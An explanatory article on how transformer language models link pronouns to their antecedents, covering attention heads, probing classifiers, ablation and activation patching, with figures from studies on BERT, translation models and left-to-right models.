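# How transformer language models link pronouns to their antecedents

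## Pronouns, antecedents and the parts of a transformer

A pronoun is a word such as "she", "it" or "they" that takes its meaning from something else, usually an earlier expression in the text, called its antecedent. In "Mary lost her keys, so she called a locksmith", "Mary" is the antecedent of both "her" and "she". Two expressions that refer to the same entity corefer, and this relation is called coreference.

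A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in text. The training text doesn't mark which antecedent each pronoun refers to, yet models routinely write "she" for Mary and "he" for John, so something inside them must connect the words. Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Researchers with access to a transformer's weights can inspect and change every number in it, so they can use experiments to study how it connects pronouns to their antecedents.

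In *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call any expression that refers to an entity a "mention" and group all mentions of one entity into a chain. In their example, a news item about an executive, the chain is "Victoria Chen", "her", "the 38-year-old", "she". So a pronoun can have more than one correct antecedent, and the nearest is often another pronoun. A pronoun's candidate antecedents are all the earlier expressions that could be its antecedent, including the wrong ones.

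Some pronouns come before their antecedents, as in "Before she sat down, Mary opened the window". Others refer to nothing, like the "it" in "it is raining". Jurafsky and Martin estimate that between a quarter and a half of the uses of "it" in English have no antecedent. Most experiments on language models avoid both cases by using short sentences in which the antecedent comes first.

### What settles the reference

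Agreement and grammar can rule out candidate antecedents. "The chefs" is plural, so it can't normally be the antecedent of "she". In "Maryam has a theorem. It is exciting", gender leaves only the theorem, because English doesn't normally use "it" for a named person. Number agreement isn't strict, since "they" can refer to a company or to a single person, and Shakespeare already used it for a single person. Grammar adds restrictions within a sentence. In "Janet bought herself a bottle of fish sauce", Janet is both buyer and recipient, but if "herself" is changed to "her", the recipient must be someone else.

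Other cues only make one candidate more likely than another. Recent candidates have an advantage, since pronouns usually refer to something no more than a sentence or two back. Prominent candidates also have an advantage, and the subject of a sentence is more prominent than its object. In "Billy went to the bar with Jim. He ordered rum" (adapted from Jurafsky and Martin), most readers take "he" to be Billy, and if the names are swapped, they take it to be Jim. The verb can override this preference. "He lost the laptop" is about John after "John telephoned Bill", but about Bill after "John criticized Bill", presumably because people are criticized for things they did themselves. That reasoning is close to world knowledge, which alone determines the antecedent in "I ate the soup in my new bowl after cooking it for hours" (people don't cook bowls) and in Winograd sentences, which are pairs where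 changing one word changes the antecedent.

The cues to a pronoun's antecedent tend to occur together. In "Mary met John. She smiled", Mary is the only woman, the subject and the first name in the text. A component that responds to "Mary" could be responding to any of these cues, and researchers can separate them only by using sentences that vary one cue while holding the others fixed.

### Interpreting a pronoun and producing one

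Experiments on language models mix two tasks. In interpretation, the model has to work out which candidate a pronoun already in the text refers to. In production, the text stops just before a pronoun, and the model has to predict which pronoun comes next. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) uses a production task in which a model can continue "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" with "her" or "them".

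Where to look in the model for information about the antecedent depends on the task. In interpretation, the text already contains the pronoun, and the model's internal vector at the pronoun may carry this information. In production, the model hasn't written the pronoun yet, so the information that selects it has to be available at the last word of the prompt. The tasks also differ in what a correct answer proves. If a model writes "she" after a sentence about Mary and John, it has picked out a gender and therefore a person. After a sentence about Mary and Anna, "she" fits both women, so its probability doesn't show which one the continuation is about.

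Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, ran into this problem. (By "production" they mean the choice of whom to mention next, not the choice of pronoun.) When people continue the story after "John infuriated Bill", they tend to go on about John. After "John praised Bill" they tend to go on about Bill. If the next sentence already begins with "He", people lean further towards the subject, John, in both cases. The reason lies in how people use pronouns: they are likelier to use one for a subject than for an object, and readers take that into account. Bayes' rule expresses the connection:

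$$P(\text{referent} \mid \text{pronoun}) \propto P(\text{pronoun} \mid \text{referent}) \times P(\text{referent})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer is equally likely to mention John or Bill next, and uses "he" for 80% of mentions of John, the subject, and 40% of mentions of Bill, the object. Seeing "he" then raises the probability that the writer means John from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67.

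Lam and colleagues tested for the same shift in three open models and GPT-4o, using 271 verbs and pairs of names of the same gender. The probability of "he" doesn't show which of two men it refers to, so they had to ask the models in words. In people, the preference for the subject was 16.8 percentage points stronger in interpretation for verbs like "infuriate" and 35.2 points stronger for verbs like "praise". Llama 3.3 70B came close under one style of prompt, with 20.8 and 31 points. Most other combinations of model and prompt did not reproduce the human pattern. The answers depended so heavily on the wording that they are weak evidence about what the models compute, but they are a good reason not to assume that a result on one task holds for the other.

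### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original design). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

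Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vectors after layer $\ell$ as a running sum, leaving aside a rescaling step:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and the running sum is the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats the residual stream as a shared communication channel, because each component's output is added to the sum and can therefore influence any later component. For example, an early layer could add "female, singular" to the vector at "Mary", and a head ten layers later could use that information.

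After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The logits are also sums, so a researcher can calculate how much each head directly adds to the logit of "she" compared with that of "he", as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains.

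### One attention head, with numbers

An attention head gives each position a weighted mix of information from other positions. From the residual stream at every position it computes three vectors, using three matrices learned in training. The query represents what a position looks for, the key what a position offers for matching, and the value what the head copies from it. For a head working at position $i$, the weight on position $j$ is

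$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

where $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ the key and $d_k$ the number of entries in each. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when query and key point in similar directions. The exponentials and the division make up the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues write the calculation for all positions at once, with the values included, as $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$.

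Suppose that in "Mary met John and she", only the two names can receive attention from "she". After division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the query at "she" scores 2.0 against the key at "Mary" and 0.5 against the key at "John". Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, Mary's weight is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), about 0.82, and John's is about 0.18. Only the gap between the scores matters, so 5.0 and 3.5 would give the same weights. In a real model, every visible token gets some weight. Eight more tokens with a score of 0 would lower Mary's weight to about 0.43, even with the scores for Mary and John unchanged.

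The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the weights from becoming all-or-nothing. In the original transformer $d_k$ was 64, so scores of 2.0 and 0.5 correspond to dot products of 16 and 4. Applying softmax directly to these dot products would give Mary a weight of more than 0.99999. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products leave extremely small gradients, which would make the weights hard to adjust during training.

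The attention weights determine how much the head copies from each position, and the value vectors determine what it copies. In the example, the head computes $0.82\,v_{\text{Mary}} + 0.18\,v_{\text{John}}$, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "she". The vector $v_{\text{Mary}}$ contains whatever the head's value matrix extracts from the residual stream at "Mary", which might be the name, just the gender, or the fact that the word was a subject. A head could therefore put nearly all its weight on "Mary" without copying anything that identifies her.

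Ferrando and colleagues warn that attention weights alone leave out the length of the value vectors, which also affects how much each token contributes. If $v_{\text{Mary}}$ had length 0.1 and $v_{\text{John}}$ length 1.0, their contributions would have lengths of about 0.08 and 0.18. John would then contribute more than twice as much as Mary, although its attention weight is less than a quarter of Mary's.

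A layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds up their outputs. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

### Why reading direction matters

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, distinguish the two main kinds of language model by their training. A left-to-right model learns to predict the next word from earlier text only. A masked model learns to fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides, and Google's BERT is the most widely used model of this kind. Both kinds use the same attention formula, but a left-to-right model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so those positions get zero weight.

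The word that determines a pronoun's antecedent can come after the pronoun. In "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", "it" refers to the animal, but changing "tired" to "wide" makes it refer to the street. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, showed a head in an English-to-French translation model whose attention from "it" shifted between the two nouns accordingly. That head was in the encoder, which processes the whole English sentence at once, so the vector at "it" could draw on the last word.

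In a left-to-right model, the vectors at "it" are the same for both sentences in every layer, because the sentences are identical up to and including that word. The vectors may encode that both candidates are open or favour one of them, but they do the same in both sentences. *When Only Time Will Tell* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2024) calls such vectors static, because the model doesn't update them as new words arrive. The model has to choose the antecedent at "tired" or "wide", or later, where heads can draw on "it" and both nouns. A researcher who examined only the pronoun's vectors would find no trace of the choice and might wrongly conclude that the model never makes it.

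Masked models don't have this limit, so a word's vector can change as later words arrive. Madureira and colleagues gave BERT sentences one word at a time, recomputing everything at each step, and measured how far each word's final-layer vector shifted as the text after it grew. On average, the next word shifted it by a cosine distance of 0.34 to 0.39 (0 means no change in direction), and the word after that by roughly 0.1. These figures come from control sentences, which lacked the misleading openings the study was about, so revision seems to be routine in BERT. Current chatbots run on left-to-right models, so findings about BERT's vectors at a pronoun may not apply to them.

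Writing the text twice in a row works around this problem and also confirms its cause. The second "it" comes after the first "tired" and can attend to it. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) tested this on Mistral-7B, a left-to-right model, using sentences with the same beginning and different endings. When the model reads each sentence once, the vectors for the shared beginning are identical by construction, but in the second copy of a repeated sentence they differed according to the ending. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) explains that with two copies, the attention weights form three non-zero blocks, and in the block that runs from the second copy to the first, every token can attend to the entire sentence.

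### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect is the attention pattern, which shows which earlier tokens get the most weight from a head at the pronoun. A pattern can show a route by which information could pass from "Mary" to "she", but not that the head copies anything relevant or that the output depends on it. Barez and colleagues cite work in which attention weights correlated only weakly with causal importance.

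A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to test whether they contain particular information. To probe for antecedents, researchers might collect the vectors at a few thousand pronouns, label each with the correct candidate, train the classifier on some and test it on the rest. High accuracy can show that the information is present in the vectors, but not that the model uses it. A flexible classifier can also score well by learning the task itself, so researchers usually train the same probe on random labels for comparison. If it scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, the 90% is weak evidence that the vectors contain information about antecedents.

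Ablation removes a component's output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many inputs. A drop in performance can show that the model's behaviour depends on the component, but a component may contribute even if removing it causes no drop, since other components may do the same job or make up for the loss. Zeroing can also put the model into a state that never arises in normal use, so part of the drop may come from damage that isn't specific to pronouns.

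Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an internal vector from one run with the matching vector from another run and measures how the output changes. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the prompts are "Paris is in" and "Rome is in", and copying one feed-forward output from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the answer from Italy to France. With pronouns, the two runs could be a sentence about Mary and the same sentence about John, and the measure could be the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". Suppose this difference is +2 in the Mary run, −2 in the John run, and +1 in the John run after the patch. The patch has moved the output 3 of the 4 units between the runs, a recovery of 0.75. A large recovery can show that the patched vector carries information that changes the choice of pronoun, but not that this information is found only there. The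 choice of prompts also limits the conclusion, because swapping Mary for John changes the name as well as the gender, and the patch carries both. Path patching narrows the intervention to a single route between two components.

Researchers use ablation and patching to try to isolate a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. Removing the circuit should break the behaviour, and keeping only the circuit, with everything outside it patched from a contrasting run, should preserve it. Barez and colleagues write that small circuits rarely pass both tests, and that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

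## Attention heads that point from a mention to its antecedent

If a model connects "she" to "Mary" by copying information directly from one position to the other, some attention head must attend from "she" to "Mary". The simplest way to look for such a head is to run the model on text with known coreference chains and check where each head attends. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues did this for BERT in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), and most later work on coreference in attention heads builds on their result.

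### One head in BERT

The base-sized BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so Clark and colleagues had 144 heads to check. They used texts from CoNLL-2012, a standard collection in which annotators marked the coreference chains. Without training anything, they took the main word of each mention ("executive" in "the young executive") and looked up which other word received the most attention from it in a given head. They counted a hit if that word was the main word of any of the mention's antecedents. A head's antecedent selection accuracy is its percentage of hits.

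They compared the heads with three baselines. One picks the nearest other mention, and another picks the nearest mention with the same main word. The third is a small rule-based system that looks for a mention with exactly the same wording, then for one with the same main word, then for one that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally accepts any mention. It returns the nearest mention that passes the earliest of these tests. The best head was the one they label 5-4 (layer 5, head 4):

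| Method | All mentions | Pronouns | Names | Other noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Same main word | 52% | 47% | 67% | 40% |
| Rule-based system | 69% | 70% | 77% | 60% |
| BERT head 5-4 | 65% | 64% | 73% | 58% |

Head 5-4 scored 13 points above string matching overall and 4 points below the rule-based system. On pronouns, those gaps were 17 and 6 points. This is strong performance for a single head in a model trained without coreference labels. A neural system trained for coreference reached 83%, but on full-length documents, so the comparison is rough.

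The pronoun score is less impressive than it looks, because attending to any antecedent counts as correct. In a chain like "Victoria Chen", "her", "she", "she", the last "she" counts if it attends to the previous "she". The same-word baseline can only link a pronoun to another copy of itself, yet it gets 47%. So a good part of the head's 64% could come from matching identical pronouns, which doesn't identify who "she" is unless the earlier "she" already carries that information. Clark and colleagues also cut documents to 128 tokens, so the result doesn't cover antecedents several paragraphs back, where attention may be weaker.

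Accuracy also doesn't measure how much attention the antecedent gets. BERT's input contains special marker tokens, including a separator at the end of each segment, and Clark and colleagues skipped these when they looked for the most-attended word. (They report that including them makes little difference for most heads.) A head that put 90% of its weight on the separator, 3% on the antecedent and less on every other word would count as correct. Such a case is plausible, since over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators. Clark and colleagues also computed how much small changes in this attention affect BERT's training loss. From layer 5 on, they have almost no effect, so even the largest attention weights often matter little. They guess that a head attends to the separator as a way of doing nothing when its function doesn't apply to the current word.

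### Reflexives and the confusion score

In ordinary text, a head can find antecedents using several cues at once, including repetition and closeness. Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) used artificial sentences in *Open Sesame* to separate some of these cues. They studied reflexives such as "himself", where grammar tightly restricts the choice of antecedent. In "the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself", only the lord can be the antecedent, although the prince is closer and also male.

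Their measure, the confusion score, compares the attention from the reflexive to the true antecedent with its attention to all the candidates together. For layer $\ell$, with the antecedent $x_1$, the candidates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the reflexive $Y$,

$$\text{conf}_\ell = -\log_2 \frac{\text{attn}_\ell(x_1, Y)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{attn}_\ell(x_i, Y)}$$

where $\text{attn}_\ell$ is the attention weight averaged over all heads in the layer. If all of the attention on candidates goes to the antecedent, the score is 0. An even split gives 1 for two candidates and about 1.6 for three.

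Lin and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences for each of eight sentence types and averaged the score over BERT's layers. For the lord and the prince, the score was 0.99, almost an even split. Changing the prince to a princess, so that gender rules her out too, lowered it only to 0.89, which means the lord received about 54% of the attention. The score was 1.01 for "the lord could comfort the wizard by himself", where grammar also allows the wizard as the antecedent. BERT's average attention to a candidate therefore hardly depended on whether grammar permitted it. Sentences with three candidates scored from 1.39 to 1.57, also not far below the score for an even split.

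In a regression on the scores, a wrong candidate of the same gender raised confusion by 0.60 when it was the object of the sentence and by 0.57 when it was inside a relative clause, where grammar rules it out as the antecedent. A wrong candidate of the other gender raised confusion by 0.50 and 0.49 in the same positions. Gender therefore changed the effect by about 0.1, and grammatical position changed it by at most 0.03. Confusion also fell by about 0.03 with each layer, so later layers separated the candidates somewhat better.

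These results are compatible with those of Clark and colleagues, though they look much worse for BERT. Suppose that all twelve heads in a layer give the candidates the same total weight, but one head puts all of it on the lord while the other eleven split it evenly. The lord's average share is then 6.5/12, about 54%, and the confusion score is 0.88, almost exactly what Lin and colleagues found for the lord and the princess. An average over heads therefore can't rule out a specialist, and the best head's score doesn't describe the other 143 heads.

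Neither measurement shows whether BERT needs the attention. In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) made all the heads in one of BERT's first six layers spread their attention uniformly, then tested the model's grammar on sets of sentences, including some with reflexives. On simple reflexive sentences, accuracy stayed between 91% and 100%, against 94% for the intact model. When a relative clause separated the antecedent from the reflexive, the intact model scored 80%. Making attention uniform in layer 4 lowered this to 68%, and doing so in layer 5 lowered it to 66%, while changing any of the other four layers made little difference. So attention in the middle of the network matters for harder reflexives. Head 5-4 is in one of those two layers, but the intervention disabled all of the layer's heads together, so the drop can't be attributed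 to any one head.

### Good models without a coreference head

While studying training speed, Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020), in *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, found evidence that a model does not have to develop a head like 5-4 to predict words well. They trained RoBERTa, a masked model closely related to BERT, with an added penalty that pushed heads towards fixed patterns such as attending to the next token, the previous token or the first token of the text. They gradually reduced the penalty to zero during training. They guided half the heads in each layer in one version and all of them in another.

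They then applied the test of Clark and colleagues to each model's best head, on CoNLL-2012 and on 10,000 artificial examples like "The CEO led her company to success". Each artificial example had an extra sentence that added a wrong candidate. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts hidden words in new text, so lower is better.

| Model | Validation loss | CoNLL-2012, all mentions | CoNLL-2012, pronouns | Artificial sentences |
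|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.0 | 50% | 47% | 27% |
| Trained without guidance | 2.47 | 68% | 69% | 87% |
| Half the heads guided | 2.29 | 28% | 32% | 84% |
| All heads guided | 2.31 | 21% | 21% | 0% |

Both guided models predicted hidden words better than the unguided one. A loss of 2.47 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 8% for the correct word, and a loss of 2.29 to about 10%. Yet on CoNLL-2012, the guided models' best heads found antecedents far less often than the unguided model's best head, and less often than even the best head of a model with random weights.

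The evidence is good that a low loss doesn't require a single head of this kind, but it doesn't show more than that. The half-guided model still had a head that got 84% of the artificial sentences right, so only the fully guided model lacked a coreference head on both tests. The loss also covers all hidden words, few of which are pronouns, so a model could lower its loss while getting worse at pronouns. The unguided model was also a weak baseline. Deshpande and Narasimhan trained for at most four days on eight GPUs, and unguided models of this size were hard to train. The published RoBERTa, which had about ten times as much training data and did much better on language understanding tasks, had the best coreference head of all, at 74%.

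The untrained model's scores for pronouns, names and other noun phrases (47%, 60% and 41%) are close to those Clark and colleagues got by matching main words (47%, 67% and 40%). Before training, copies of a word start from vectors that differ only by position, so the best of many random heads may simply be finding repeated words. If so, head 5-4 should be judged against the untrained model's score of about 50%, and training accounts for roughly the last 15 points.

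Ambiguous pronouns are a harder test because repetition doesn't help. In *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) collected 8,908 pronoun-name pairs from Wikipedia passages in which two people of the same gender are candidates. They balanced the data so that the first and second names were correct equally often. Among other methods, they tested the attention of a transformer trained to translate English into German. For each of the 48 heads in the part that reads the English text, they picked the candidate with the strongest attention link to the pronoun. They scored the picks by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted links that are correct) and recall (the share of correct links that are predicted).

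Of the 48 heads, 45 scored between 43 and 48, about as well as the simple rule of picking the nearest name, which scores 46.4. The best two heads scored 55.0 and 52.9. Webster and colleagues found that different heads specialised in coreference in different trained models, so a label such as "5-4" identifies a coreference head only for one training run.

They also trained a small classifier to combine the heads' predictions, using a statistical filter to keep only the three most informative of the 48 heads. The combination scored 56.2 against 55.0 for the best single head, and 62.3 against 58.1 when the only candidates were the two annotated names. So at least two heads carried different useful information. The gain is modest, though, and a rule that does not use a model's internals did better than both the combination and the best single head. If the pronoun is a subject or a direct object,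 the rule picks the closest name with the same role. It scored 65.2 and 69.2 in the two settings.

### Changing where a head attends

All the measurements on individual heads so far are observational. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2025) changed the attention between a pronoun and its antecedent, one head at a time, to see whether this changed the model's choice of pronoun.

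Mąka and colleagues used translation because it makes the choice of antecedent visible. German nouns have grammatical gender, so "it" becomes "sie" if it refers to a cup (*die Tasse*) and "er" if it refers to a plate (*der Teller*). The antecedent is often in an earlier sentence, so the model needs that sentence as input too. They further trained two existing translation models on text with one preceding sentence. The models were OPUS-MT (English to German, 6 layers with 8 heads each) and a small version of Meta's multilingual NLLB-200 (12 layers with 16 heads each). They also trained a version of OPUS-MT with three preceding sentences.

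Both models have an encoder that reads the English and a decoder that writes the German from left to right, so there are three places to look for relevant heads. Encoder heads can link the English pronoun to its English antecedent. Cross-attention heads, which connect the decoder to the encoder, can link the German pronoun to the English pronoun or the English antecedent. Decoder heads can link the German pronoun to the German antecedent, either at the position from which the model predicts that noun or at the next position, where it reads the noun as input. Here, "the German pronoun" means the position from which the model predicts the pronoun, before writing it.

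Performance was measured with contrastive test sets. For each example, the model gets the English sentence, the context in both languages and several translations that differ only in the pronoun. It is right if it gives the correct translation the highest probability. The German test set, ContraPro, has 12,000 examples from film subtitles, and a similar French set has 14,000. Before any intervention, OPUS-MT scored 78.4% with one context sentence and 79.1% with three. NLLB-200 scored 78.0% for German and 91.9% for French.

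For every head, Mąka and colleagues calculated the average attention on each of these links and how well it correlated with a correct answer. Then came the intervention. They set the total weight from the pronoun to the antecedent to a chosen value $C$, usually 0.01 or 0.99, without touching the raw scores of the other tokens. If the antecedent consists of the tokens in a set $\mathcal{X}$, each of them gets the new raw score

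$$\tilde{H} = \log\left(\frac{C}{|\mathcal{X}|\,(1-C)} \sum_{k \notin \mathcal{X}} \exp(H_k)\right)$$

where $H_k$ is the original score of token $k$ before the softmax. Take the earlier example of a head at "she", where "Mary" scored 2.0, "John" 0.5 and eight other tokens 0, which gave Mary a weight of about 0.43. The exponentials of the other scores sum to 9.65. To raise Mary's weight to 0.99, her score has to become $\log(99 \times 9.65)$, about 6.9. To lower it to 0.01, the score has to become $\log(9.65/99)$, about −2.3. The other tokens share what is left in the same proportions as before.

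With $C = 0.99$, these other tokens share only 1% of the head's attention, which can damage whatever else the head was doing. Mąka and colleagues therefore ignored drops in accuracy at 0.99 and, for the same reason, gains at 0.01. A drop at 0.01 means the model was relying on the head's attention to the antecedent, while a gain at 0.99 means the head could help more than it does.

The strongest effects came from the decoder. Head d-6-4 of OPUS-MT (decoder, layer 6, head 4) attended to the German antecedent, and its attention correlated with correct answers at above 0.3. Lowering that attention to 0.01 reduced accuracy by more than 10 points. Raising it to 0.99 increased accuracy by 5.2 points with one context sentence and 7.2 with three.

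Changing the attention of many other heads did not affect accuracy. Six cross-attention heads in OPUS-MT attended clearly from the German pronoun to the English one, but changing them affected accuracy for only two, and for one of those only weakly. In NLLB-200, one encoder head, e-12-4, attended from the English pronoun to its English antecedent when translating into German, but changing its attention had no effect. At least four encoder heads did the same when translating into French, and changing them had no effect either. The same was true of four cross-attention heads and one decoder head that attended to their links in the French test. The model's 92% accuracy in French leaves less room for gains, but that doesn't explain why setting the attention to 0.01 did not lower accuracy.

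The task may partly explain this. An English noun has no grammatical gender, so an encoder head that correctly links "it" to "cup" still hasn't supplied the gender the model needs to choose "sie". The German noun supplies it more directly, which would fit the finding that decoder heads matter most. However, Mąka and colleagues gave the models a correct German context. In real use, the context would be the model's own translation, including any errors.

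Some heads, which Mąka and colleagues call underutilised, did not normally attend to the antecedent but improved results when forced to. Encoder head e-2-8 in OPUS-MT added up to 2 points, and decoder heads d-10-6 and d-9-10 in NLLB-200 added about 3 and 2. These gains need careful interpretation because the intervention uses the annotated antecedent, which a model in normal use has to find by itself.

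They dealt with this by retraining only the query and key matrices of selected heads, so that the heads would learn to attend to the antecedent without help. The training examples came from a different collection of texts. For OPUS-MT with three context sentences, accuracy on ContraPro was:

| Head | Link from the German pronoun to | Forced to 0.99 | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | – | 79.1% | 79.1% |
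| d-6-4 | German antecedent, as predicted | 86.3% | 82.0% |
| d-6-6 | German antecedent, as predicted | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| d-6-7 | German antecedent, as read back in | 82.7% | 80.9% |
| c-5-1 | English pronoun | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Retraining d-6-4 kept 3.0 of the 7.2 points. The largest lasting gain, about 5 points, came from the same head in the single-sentence version of OPUS-MT, tested on examples with the antecedent in the same sentence as the pronoun. General translation quality stayed the same throughout. The head could therefore improve pronoun translation, but with three sentences of context it often failed to find the antecedent. Either there were too few training examples with distant antecedents, or the vectors it receives don't contain enough information to identify the right noun.

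### Why attending and influencing come apart

Separate matrices control where a head attends and what it copies, so a head can attend to the antecedent but copy something irrelevant to the pronoun, such as the antecedent's position. In the underutilised heads, by contrast, the value and output matrices pass on useful information about the antecedent when the head attends to it, but the queries and keys don't direct attention there.

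Alternatively, the copied information may be relevant but redundant because another head also delivers it. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, studied this in four left-to-right language models, which makes the results more relevant to current chatbots. In EuroLLM 1.7B, a small European model, head 14-9 attends strongly from the position that predicts the German pronoun to the English pronoun. They set this attention to eleven values from 0.01 to 0.99, and accuracy never moved outside the margin of error. More attention didn't help and less didn't hurt, which suggests that the lack of improvement wasn't because the head was already working as well as possible.

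The 2026 study suggests redundancy as the reason, since a neighbouring head, 15-9, attends to nearly the same place. This is plausible, but changing one head at a time can't establish it. Removing both heads together would test it directly. The earlier study of OPUS-MT and NLLB-200 did change heads in pairs, but only heads that had improved accuracy. Their gains mostly added up, with an overlap below 30%, so those heads were not copies of one another. It is not known whether the unresponsive heads have a backup or just do nothing for pronouns.

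Attention patterns can also fail to reveal heads that matter. After several layers, the vector at a word contains information from other words, so a head may get Mary's gender from a verb or comma that an earlier head copied it to, without attending to "Mary" at all. Correlation with correct answers is an unreliable guide too, since some heads in the translation models correlated only weakly but still had a large effect when changed.

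Attention can still be useful for finding heads worth testing. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) studied language models adapted for translation. They looked at the link from the person to the pronoun, rather than from the pronoun to the person. If a cook makes soup for a housekeeper "because she helped clean the room", an Italian translation needs a feminine article for the housekeeper, and only "she" reveals the gender. They ranked all heads by their attention to "he" or "she" when the model writes the profession, then ablated the top-ranked heads by setting their outputs to zero.

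In TowerInstruct, removing 4 of 1,024 heads turned 74% of the correct feminine articles in Italian into masculine ones, while removing up to 20 random heads changed almost nothing. In a newer model, TowerPlus, removing 7 of 672 heads made the same change in 27% of cases. The test covered only sentences that the model had translated correctly with both "he" and "she". For Italian, these were a third of the sentences in TowerInstruct and 64% in TowerPlus. In these sentences, attention patterns identified heads that affect the choice of article.

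However, only 9.5% of masculine articles switched in TowerInstruct and 0.6% in TowerPlus, even though Manna and colleagues had ranked the heads for "he" separately. This is probably because the models write masculine forms by default. When "they" replaced "he" or "she", TowerInstruct chose the masculine in 76% of cases and TowerPlus in 89%. The output can therefore be the same without a particular head, even if that head attends to "he" and copies its gender.

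A head's rank was not a good guide to its importance either. In GemmaX2, the third model, removing the top-ranked head lowered the probability of the correct feminine article, but a larger drop came only after removing the seventh head in Italian and French and the twelfth in Spanish. Because the heads were removed cumulatively, the late drop could also mean that the earlier heads were redundant with one another. Researchers can avoid relying on the ranking by intervening first and looking at attention afterwards. Dang and colleagues did this with two heads in the language model Qwen3, which turned out to attend to antecedents.

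## Probing hidden states for who a pronoun refers to

A head that attends from "she" to "Mary" may copy Mary's name, her gender or nothing useful into the vector at "she". Probes test whether that vector contains information that singles out Mary. Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020) probed two models in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*. They expected to find grammatical facts about pronouns, such as gender and number, but not the fact that a pronoun and its antecedent refer to the same entity.

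### A probe that picks the antecedent

Both models process text from left to right. Transformer-XL is a transformer with 151 million parameters. AWD-LSTM has 126 million and uses an older design, the LSTM, which processes one word at a time and stores information from earlier text in a fixed-size memory. Unlike a transformer, it can't look back at "Mary" when it reaches "she". Both models were trained on the same Wikipedia text, but Transformer-XL predicts words better (a perplexity of 24 against 33, where lower is better), so attention alone may not explain any lead it has on pronouns.

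The pronouns came from OntoNotes, the annotated corpus behind CoNLL-2012. Sorodoc and colleagues took every pronoun with at least one antecedent among the previous 60 tokens, and asked the probe to point to a token of an antecedent. For the pronoun and each earlier token, the probe gets the vector $h$ from the model's last layer and transforms it:

$$o_i = \text{ReLU}(W h_i + b)$$

ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The probe then scores each token $i$ by the dot product $o_i \cdot o_t$, where $o_i$ and $o_t$ are the transformed vectors for the token and the pronoun. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, not the language model, to raise the probability of the correct tokens.

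This resembles an attention head, except that a head has separate matrices for queries and keys, while here one matrix transforms both words. A high score therefore means that the pronoun and candidate share features. For example, the transformed vectors might have three entries, for "female", "singular" and "this particular woman". If "she" and "Mary" are both (2, 1, 0) and "John" is (0, 1, 0), the scores are 5 and 1, and Mary gets 98% of the probability between them. The probe succeeds without any information about who Mary is. If Anna, also (2, 1, 0), replaced John, both women would score 5 and get 50% each. If the third entry were then 1 for both "she" and "Mary", Mary would score 6 against Anna's 5 and get 73%.

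Sorodoc and colleagues swapped the corpus's usual training and test sets, which left 4,949 pronouns for training and 45,665 for testing. The results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nearest annotated mention | 56.1% |
| Nearest copy of the same pronoun | 61.3% |
| Most similar vector, no training (LSTM) | 41.7% |
| Most similar vector, no training (transformer) | 48.5% |
| Probe on the LSTM | 64.8% |
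| Probe on the transformer | 75.9% |

The transformer's vectors clearly contain more information than a rule about repeated pronouns would need, but the LSTM beats that rule by only 3.5 points. However, like the test of BERT's heads, this test counts an earlier copy of the same pronoun as correct. When the transformer probe chose a word in a coreference chain, that word was a pronoun 59% of the time.

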